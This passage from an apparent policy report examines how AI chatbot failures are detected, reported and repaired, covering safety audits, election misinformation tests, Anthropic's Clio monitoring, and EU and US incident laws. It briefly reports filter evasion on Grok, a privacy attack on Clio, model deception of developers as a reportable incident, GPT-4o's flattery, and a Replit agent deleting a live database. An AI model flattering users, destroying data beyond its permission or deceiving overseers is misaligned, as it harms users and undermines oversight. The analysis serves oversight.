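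Only ChatGPT had a large gap, 24 percentage points in favour of the app, and the audit cannot determine the cause. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, whereas the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The app's extra safeguards may have stopped some attacks, but the smaller model may also have written less convincing and less specific answers, which score lower even when the model has not refused.

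That problem is hard to avoid, because a company can change the model behind its app without asking the people who test it. Steel and colleagues also reached the APIs through a broker, OpenRouter, which may have passed some requests to a different host. They argue that the law should therefore apply to the whole product, including the choice of model. This makes sense for protecting users, who use the product as a whole, but it doesn't explain why one surface fails more than another.

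The audit used new accounts with no history, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes the memory that builds up in a long-used private app. It also simulated someone who was trying to get harmful content, not a vulnerable person who drifts towards it over months. For intimate images, it tested only whether the products would help find tools to make them, not whether they would create the images themselves, so its results can't be compared with the Grok figures.

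Steel and colleagues give another reason why such tests are necessary. A chatbot that refuses too much loses customers, and its developer soon notices. People harmed by a chatbot seldom switch to a competitor, and often nobody else finds out about the harm. If that is right, commercial pressure will correct excessive caution on a private surface much faster than excessive compliance.

### Wrong answers about voting

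The choice of interface became a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit, had commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions as the source of their questions about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. IFPG and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

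Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted that answer might have discovered the mistake only when it was too late to register.

McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and asked the companies for comment. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that part of the research had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of McQue's story, IFPG said a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

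Anthropic's objection is plausible, because its app has a system prompt that the API lacks. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's election safeguards also include directing people to accurate voting information. A wrong deadline next to a prominent link to an official election website is less dangerous than the same deadline by itself. A test that scores only the text of an answer could rate the two "comparable" even though their consequences for a voter would differ.

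But the reply says only that safeguards may have been missing, not that the app would have given the correct deadline. The Canadian audit is also a reason for caution, since switching from an API to an app made a clear difference for one of the three products tested both ways. IFPG's comparison would be the best evidence here if it included all the questions and answers, with the questions asked on the same days through both interfaces. Without those details, one in three is a reasonable estimate for the version of Claude that IFPG tested, but a less certain one for the app most voters would have used.

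Testers have known about this problem for years. Before the 2024 election, a group of experts, including local election officials, rated half of the answers from five leading models as inaccurate. Those tests also used APIs, and the Los Angeles Times article about them, *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), acknowledged that chatbot websites do not always give the same answers. Testers still use APIs because software can send them thousands of questions cheaply. IFPG's project had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

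NPR also ran its own smaller test with five chatbots and three invented New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, in some of which the user said they were in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

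Anthropic made a similar point with figures that outsiders could not have produced. In its analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in September, about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. The share concerning elections or voting had risen to more than 5% by Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

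Exposure to election errors in the app therefore rose roughly tenfold in about six weeks, relative to other conversations. An error rate that mattered little in September could have affected many more people in the last days of the campaign, when they also had the least time to find correct information elsewhere.

Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions in its Claude app to improve answers to requests for voting advice. Such updates do not apply to the API, so a company that had built a voting guide on Claude would have to notice the problem and write its own instructions.

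## Who is able to look, and who must report

Anthropic keeps copies of its users' conversations, so it could measure how many concerned elections. Outsiders could not produce that figure, but they counted Grok's sexualised images on X within days. Laws in the EU and some US states now require companies to look for certain failures and report them. These laws cover public platforms and search engines more fully than private chats or workplace tools, where most reporting duties concern deaths and disasters.

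Even a company with every record has to decide what to look for. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, AI 800-4, 2026) divides monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A log entry showing that a chatbot replied in two seconds without an error message is useful for monitoring operations, but it doesn't show whether the user believed a false answer, which is a question about human factors.

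### Reports and research on public platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to let people report illegal posts and to respond to the reports. National regulators can also appoint trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports a platform must handle first. Both routes depend on someone seeing the post and recognising the problem. They work much better for a sexualised photograph under a woman's own post than for a wrong date deep in a thread. A false fact-check is also usually legal, so a trusted flagger would have no reason to report it.

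The reporting tools may also be poor. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the DSA over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not given people adequate tools to report the advertisements they had spotted.

Researchers can find failures that nobody reported. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for them to get data under the DSA. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request a large platform's internal data to study systemic risks, the law's term for dangers that a service poses to society. Other researchers, including staff of non-profits, have a right to publicly accessible data. This can be enough to study a bot that posts on X, except for replies that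 the platform deleted before anyone collected them. In late 2025, however, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### How Clio summarises private chats

A provider can have software check every private chat, but serious failures are so rare that even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an app handles 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them contain a serious failure. A classifier that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Staff who read every flagged chat would find that more than 99% contained no serious failure.

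A classifier also finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic built a system called Clio to discover patterns nobody had predicted, without having staff read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A language model extracts a few attributes from each one, such as the language and what the user wanted. The model is instructed to omit private information, so a long account of losing a job at a named firm might become "asks for help rewriting a CV".

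Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centres among them, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group, until the groups stop changing. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

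A language model then reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, plus some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private details. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad category, such as writing assistance, and work down to a narrower one, such as help with a dark comedy.

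To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them.

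Clio can also find weaknesses in ordinary classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers often mistook the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures for harmful content. They flagged only 31% of a group of unconstrained role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

### What Clio misses and what it can reveal

Clio's privacy protections make rare failures hard to see. Suppose Clio only shows groups of at least 50 conversations. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about ten cases, too few to appear as their own group. Anthropic would need a sample of about five million, and all the cases would have to be placed in the same group. At the published price this would cost only about $2,400, so the main obstacle is the privacy rule. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

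Clio may also miss gradual harm, since it may sort each of a person's chats by topic without connecting them. It has no information about what people do after they close the app.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and begun to let outsiders use it indirectly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies. The researchers analysed the aggregate results but relied on Anthropic to collect the data and run the system properly.

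Such a system may find few cases. In the October study of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic reported that requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. That is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

Summaries can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that held invented medical conversations. An attacker who could add conversations to the pool and already knew a few facts about a target could make the summaries disclose the target's illness in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

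Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but commented on how feasible the attack would be. An outside audit during its pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an attacker who could both plant conversations and read the published results. The objection seems fair now that outsiders can design studies, although an attacker might need to plant very many conversations.

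They argue for formal guarantees, which a system called Urania already provides. The best-known kind is differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. For every possible set of results S,

P(S with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including someone's chat can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. But a failure that happened in only one conversation will then barely affect the results, because the guarantee hides individual conversations.

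### Search audits and company logs

Outsiders can study a search engine by sending it queries, but they do not know which queries real people send or how often. They can also easily miss rare failures. If 3,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, since a test of that size would have a 5% chance of finding none at that rate. With 5 trillion searches a year, and an AI answer on 13.7% of them, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean nearly two million dangerous answers a day.

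Access to Google's data would help. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted-researcher access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm news sites by taking away visitors. In principle, someone could use the same access to study how many people saw a wrong answer about blood tests.

In workplace tools, the employer usually has the best records. Some customers insist on zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of their traffic. This protects trade secrets and patients' files, but it makes misuse harder for the provider to notice. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of criminals who use a customer's stolen login. Each request may look normal, and the theft becomes clear only when someone compares the traffic with the customer's usual behaviour.

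Anthropic's answer is to keep the data needed for such checks in cloud storage that the customer controls. It planned to introduce this storage in phases from autumn 2026, and to give eligible customers zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until the storage was ready. This may make misuse easier to detect without handing the customer's files to Anthropic. The public learns little, however, because the evidence stays with the customer.

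Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets a five-year retention period for consumers who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. The policy does not apply to business or API customers. A researcher studying a harm that develops slowly would therefore have years of some consumers' conversations but perhaps none from a hospital.

### Why better detection can mean more reports

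A provider that looks harder for failures will usually find more of them. Suppose one company's chatbot causes 1,000 serious failures a year and the company detects 5% of them. A competitor's chatbot causes 400, and the competitor detects half. If both companies report every failure they detect, the safer product has 200 reported failures and the more dangerous one has 50.

US law, for example, requires an online provider that learns of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but does not require the provider to search for it. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Between those periods, OpenAI expanded its capacity to review material, gained many users and added more ways to upload images, so the 79-fold rise is very weak evidence of whether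 ChatGPT had become more dangerous.

Staffing also limits who is able to look. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter. A team of that size could not have reviewed more than a tiny fraction of Grok's output, so a short list of internal incident reports would not have shown that failures were rare.

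Two independent ways of finding failures can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose users complain about 40 bad conversations in a month and a classifier finds 100, with ten conversations on both lists. The classifier caught a quarter of the failures that users reported. If it also caught a quarter of all failures, there were about 400. In general,

total ≈ (found by users × found by classifier) / found by both

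The estimate will often be too low, because blatant failures are easier for both users and software to spot. But it is more informative than either count alone.

A regulator that counts every reported failure against a company gives the company a reason to search for failures less. A fairer regulator would also ask how many conversations the company checked and how it checked them. Anthropic's statement that it had found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs is more useful than the count of three alone, even though the search later proved incomplete.

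### Which AI services the Digital Services Act reaches

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess their systemic risks every year, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. They send the assessments to the Commission and later publish a version, from which they may remove confidential parts.

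X and Google Search have had these duties since 2023. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so the extra duties did not yet apply in early December. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to minors, mental well-being and elections.

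The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its assessment, but they consider this unsettled. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

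If OpenAI has to assess only search, the long private chats at issue in the lawsuits over suicide and delusion might fall largely outside the assessment. Even if the law is read more broadly, those chats would not be open to everyone, because the general right of access covers only public data. Vetted researchers could request more, but their requests would have to protect users' privacy.

The DSA does not cover a company's internal assistant, which neither publishes posts nor offers the public a search engine.

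### The case over Grok

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. One issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation of the systems that choose which posts people see on X.

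Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk or assessed it. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk and judged the controls adequate. The reports mostly treated protecting minors as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform, which would not help a child whose photograph someone else had posted and altered.

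Whether X broke the law by not assessing Grok depends partly on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it. This argument is easiest to accept for the bot that replies under posts on X, and harder for a separate website with its own users. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X had been using Grok since 2024 for purposes including generating images and adding context to posts.

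X said in January that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and announced restrictions on Grok's image tools. In early December the Commission's investigation of X over Grok was still open. Such cases take time; the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and needed more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements. If it rules against X, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

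X has both cooperated with the Commission and fought it over other DSA breaches, but this has not settled the Grok case. The Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have an EU court annul the €120 million fine, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

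### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Act's wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and to cover the generation itself. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has therefore not consented to strangers generating nude images of her from it.

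The ban applies to selling and using such systems, whether or not anyone publishes the result. This fills a gap in the DSA, whose risk assessments cover only very large services. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it could vigorously enforce the ones it has. She may be right about the bot on X, but the new ban seems much more useful against a small website that produces images in private.

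Someone still has to discover the violation. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* mentions an online complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But a victim who finds an image may not know which tool produced it. A separate rule that took effect the same day may help, because it requires generators already on the market before August to mark their output in a machine-readable format. The mark is useful only if it survives when someone copies or photographs the image.

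Software can detect nudity but cannot tell from a picture whether the person consented. Providers may therefore have to block all nude images of real people or find a reliable way to verify consent. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked companies that lead people to these tools, Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the count gives a baseline for later checks.

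### Who must report an incident

The DSA mostly requires companies to assess risks in advance. Other laws require them to report particular incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health or property | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No routine publication |
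| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same kinds of serious incident | National authorities, normally within 15 days | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
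| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator, within 72 hours | An annual report by that office |

Article 55 applies to the model on every deployment surface. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The reporting duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A death that a model causes indirectly can be reportable, so a suicide after months of private conversation might qualify. But the developer first has to learn of the death and judge whether its model contributed.

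Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing information about how its system performs in use, and Article 73 covers the reports. These rules could apply to many enterprise tools, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

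California's law, in force since January 2026, has a much narrower definition. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers injuries or deaths after a developer loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals its weights. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

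In California, therefore, neither a single teenager's suicide after using a chatbot nor the deletion of a car rental firm's bookings would normally count as a reportable incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so a duty to report it would depend on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived their developer in the way the law specifies. None of the laws in the table covers a false search summary that led to a musician losing a concert.

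California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish data from these reports. The figures should be read carefully, because an operator that gets better at recognising suicidal users will report more referrals.

### Privacy and confidential reports

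Someone caught in a delusion is unlikely to report the chatbot that encourages it, and a relative in danger cannot see the conversation, so sometimes only the provider could notice in time. This is a serious argument for automated checks on private chats, with human review when software finds signs of immediate danger.

It is a much weaker argument for having staff routinely read chats. In the earlier example, they would read about 100,000 harmless conversations a day to find 900 failures. Many of the harmless ones would presumably involve people discussing illness, abuse or grief, since such talk resembles what the classifier is meant to flag. If people expect a stranger to read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that disturbing material can distress the reviewers.

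Clio shows that a provider can learn about millions of chats without staff reading them. But Anthropic can switch off some of Clio's privacy protections for safety work, so users depend on the company's internal rules as well as on the technology. An independent audit of who looked at which conversations, and why, would give users better reason for trust than a description of the software.

Companies may also share more about their failures if they can do so confidentially. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing incident reporting systems for harms from general-purpose AI*, draw lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They treat reporter anonymity, compulsory reporting, and the inclusion of near misses as separate design choices. In American aviation, pilots and others can send accounts of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details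 before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar voluntary database for AI, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. It also cites a project that pooled data from medical malpractice claims and drew lessons that helped to sharply reduce deaths. A company that would never publish an embarrassing mistake by its AI agent might report it to such a database, and other companies could then check their own systems for the same fault.

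Confidential reporting keeps useful information from everyone outside the system. If a regulator knows that one companion app has had ten serious incidents and another none, parents would want to know which is which. Someone harmed by an AI output may need the company's name to complain or sue. It therefore makes sense to keep near misses confidential but publish severe incidents under the product's name. Such a report can describe what the AI did and how often without including anyone's conversation.

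## How failures are corrected on each surface

Once a company knows about a failure, it can remove the bad output, change the product around the model, or change the model itself. These repairs range from deleting a post, which takes seconds, to retraining a model, which can take months. The quick ones usually affect a single product and leave the cause in place, so a failure may disappear from public view long before the company fixes the cause.

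### Deleting posts and suppressing queries

Deleting a post stops new readers from seeing it but has no effect on the system's next reply. Deletion also takes much longer when there are many posts to find. xAI disabled Grok's public replies on the afternoon of 8 July 2025, and NPR reported that the company was still working to remove the antisemitic ones that night. Screenshots and news stories remained, and Grok 4 later found some of this material when it searched for its own surname. In private chats and workplace tools, deletion helps even less, because the user may already have acted on the text or copied it into a report.

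On a search page, the closest equivalent is to stop showing an AI answer for a particular query. Google did this for two questions about liver tests, and searchers then saw short excerpts from ordinary results, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The Guardian reported on 11 January 2026 that reworded searches still produced AI Overviews. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) notes that TechCrunch tried those variations several hours later and got no AI Overviews.

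A company can suppress the AI answer to a query within hours. But when Google did this for some medical searches, it still offered to answer the same question in AI Mode, its chat feature, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Google may also have missed other wordings of the question that nobody had reported.

### Changing prompts, filters and features

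A new system prompt takes effect as soon as the operator deploys it, because the model doesn't need retraining. OpenAI used one on the night of 27 April 2025 to make GPT-4o less flattering while it prepared to restore an older version. Such a change affects only the products that use that prompt. Earlier messages also stay in the input, so a long, flattering chat might continue in much the same tone.

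A prompt edit can miss the cause of a failure. NPR reports that on 8 July xAI removed an instruction that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed three different instructions, quoted by Engadget, which came from old code that an update had brought back. Deleting a line from the current prompt does not help if another part of the software still contains an older copy.

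A filter checks requests or replies without changing the model. A company with suitable software can add one within a day or so and use it in several products, but it has to connect each product separately. Filters work best on content that software can recognise by itself. A filter that catches praise of Hitler would probably let through a false statement about a fiddler's criminal record, because nothing in the wording shows that it is false. People also learn to get round filters, as users of Grok's image generator did by describing what they wanted indirectly.

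Switching off a feature is cruder but harder to get round, and it seldom extends beyond one product. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately while xAI had frozen its account on X in July 2025. Leaving private chat on was reasonable if, as xAI said, the fault affected only the bot on X. The same kind of gap did harm in January 2026, when Grok's app and website could still make sexualised images of people after X had restricted the public bot. A fault can also return if the company switches the feature back on without finding the cause.

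A restriction can cover a whole country. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes a 2023 case in Italy. After a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done about the problem. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations the authority had identified, and restored the service that spring. The restriction gave the company a commercial reason to make deeper repairs, since it had no Italian users until it made them.

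### Rolling back or retraining the model

A rollback is quick if the company still has the old version ready to run. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to an earlier GPT-4o. On 29 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users had the old version back but paying users were still waiting (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). A rollback also discards the update's improvements, which in this case included more recent data, and restores the old version's faults. Earlier versions of GPT-4o are at issue in lawsuits over suicide and delusion.

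Retraining can change the model's behaviour on every surface if every product switches to the new weights, but it is much slower. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). An urgent correction might take less time, but it still needs testing.

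Retraining can also introduce new faults. The April 2025 update that made the model flatter users was itself an attempt to improve it through training. Popchanovska and colleagues cite researchers who argue that training on human ratings may hide bad behaviour without eliminating it. If so, a retrained model could pass the test that exposed the original fault but still fail when someone words the request differently.

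### Repairing a customer's system

When a workplace tool runs on the supplier's servers, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, the supplier can usually repair it for all customers, though often in stages. Software that customers run themselves is harder to repair because each customer has to install the patch. If 5% of the customers still without the patch install it each day, about 21% will remain exposed after 30 days (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), and the supplier may not know who they are.

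Many workplace failures also depend on the customer's choices. A supplier's patch cannot move a salary spreadsheet out of a shared folder or take away an agent's password for a live database. The customer can often make these changes in minutes but has to know they are necessary, and the fault returns when someone shares another folder too widely.

A fix by one supplier also doesn't protect another's customers. Replit began separating test and live databases after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data in July 2025. PocketOS, which used a different coding agent and hosting company, lost its live database nine months later.

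### Response times in eight cases

The table gives the first restriction that clearly reduced a failure, even if a fuller repair came later. Times for Grok are Pacific.

| Case | Onset | First public report | First effective restriction | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's offensive tweets | 23 March 2016 | Within a day; exact time unknown | Suspension after about 16 hours | Tay came back online by accident a week later and got stuck in a loop |
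| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025, as the rollout began | By 27 April; exact time unknown | New system prompt late on 27 April | The restored version had faults of its own |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. | 14 May; exact time unknown | Within hours; exact time unknown | Another fault in Grok's instructions in July |
| Grok's antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m.; possibly 5 July | 8 July; exact time unknown | 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | Memes and news stories that Grok 4 later found |
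| Replit's deletion of a database | By 18 July 2025; exact time unknown | 18 July | Unknown; work on fixes continued over the weekend | Other suppliers' agents could still delete live data |
| Grok's sexualised images on X | December 2025; exact date unknown | Unknown | 8 January 2026, for people without a paid account | Revealing images on X; more explicit ones in the app and on the website |
| Google's answers on liver tests | Unknown; by May 2025 | January 2026 | By 11 January 2026 | AI Mode still offered to answer |
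| Copilot's use of confidential emails | Unknown; by 21 January 2026 | 3 February, in a notice to administrators | About 10 February, as a fix was reaching customers | Unknown whether every customer had the fix |

These cases cannot give a reliable average repair time. The first restriction took about 16 hours for Tay, 16 hours for Grok's antisemitic replies and roughly three and a half days for GPT-4o, an average of a little over a day and a half. But all three failures were obvious to many people at once. Health charities had recorded a misleading answer about liver tests by May 2025, more than seven months before Google removed the two answers. Adding that case raises the average to at least eight weeks.

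The cases with unknown onsets tend to be those nobody could see from outside, so leaving them out makes repairs look faster than they are. A failure that the company never repairs has no repair time. The result also depends on what counts as a repair, since one could equally date the GPT-4o repair to when the last paying user had the older version back.

### Which incidents draw a response

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined who responds to AI incidents. They sorted the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025, which were covered by 4,743 reports, by who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, on 48 incidents, as responses. Richards and colleagues read the material on those 48 incidents, then compared similar incidents that had and had not drawn a response. They chose this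 method because the database is not a representative sample, so its overall response rate would mean little.

The tag was supposed to mark official public statements by the developer or deployer, but only five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In all five, the organisation promised to learn from the failure but did not explain what it had learned. The other reports mostly contained comments that companies had given to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims and lawmakers.

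Incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when one organisation had both developed and deployed the system, leaving an obvious company to blame. These made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. These shares imply that about 4% of the single-organisation incidents had a response, compared with about 15% of those with an unknown developer and deployer.

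Deepfakes account for 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer, and others responded to them. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The database lists 21 responses to this incident, but none repaired the system that made the images, because nobody had identified it. The database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so deepfakes may be overrepresented compared with older kinds of incident.

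Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more substantially when they have harmed another organisation. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but launched an official inquiry within a month after it harmed another organisation. This compares two incidents, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

They also found no response from big companies whose language models other businesses had deployed. This finding matters more for workplace tools and customer-service bots, because an organisation that buys such a model may have to answer for its failures alone, even though only the developer can retrain it.

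Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract reported responses from one news article for each of 9,705 database entries. They classified the responses it found for 6,893 of those entries. Depending on the database, about 20% to 25% of the classified entries mentioned a restriction or withdrawal of the system, and 34% to 45% mentioned legal or regulatory action. Only 3% to 4% mentioned a denial or a refusal to act. Each article was the first one linked to its incident, so it may predate any repair. The researchers also did not check whether companies did what they had announced.

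### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the securities regulator. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings covered the AI failures that happened. They assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information, and looked for the same types in the risk sections of the company's filings. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the filing in force when the incident began with the company's next filing.

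In 950 cases, or 50%, neither filing disclosed the risk type. Both filings disclosed it in 845 cases, and in 99 the company disclosed it only afterwards. In the other seven, the company had dropped the risk by the next filing. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content, so the incident counted as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and neither of Alphabet's filings mentioned that kind of harm.

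This test is generous, because a general sentence about AI can count as disclosure. Even when any mention of AI harm was enough, about a quarter of the incidents went undisclosed. The filings omitted 33% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet, Meta and Snap did not disclose most risks from people relying too heavily on their chatbots, so the filings are a poor guide to harm in private chats.

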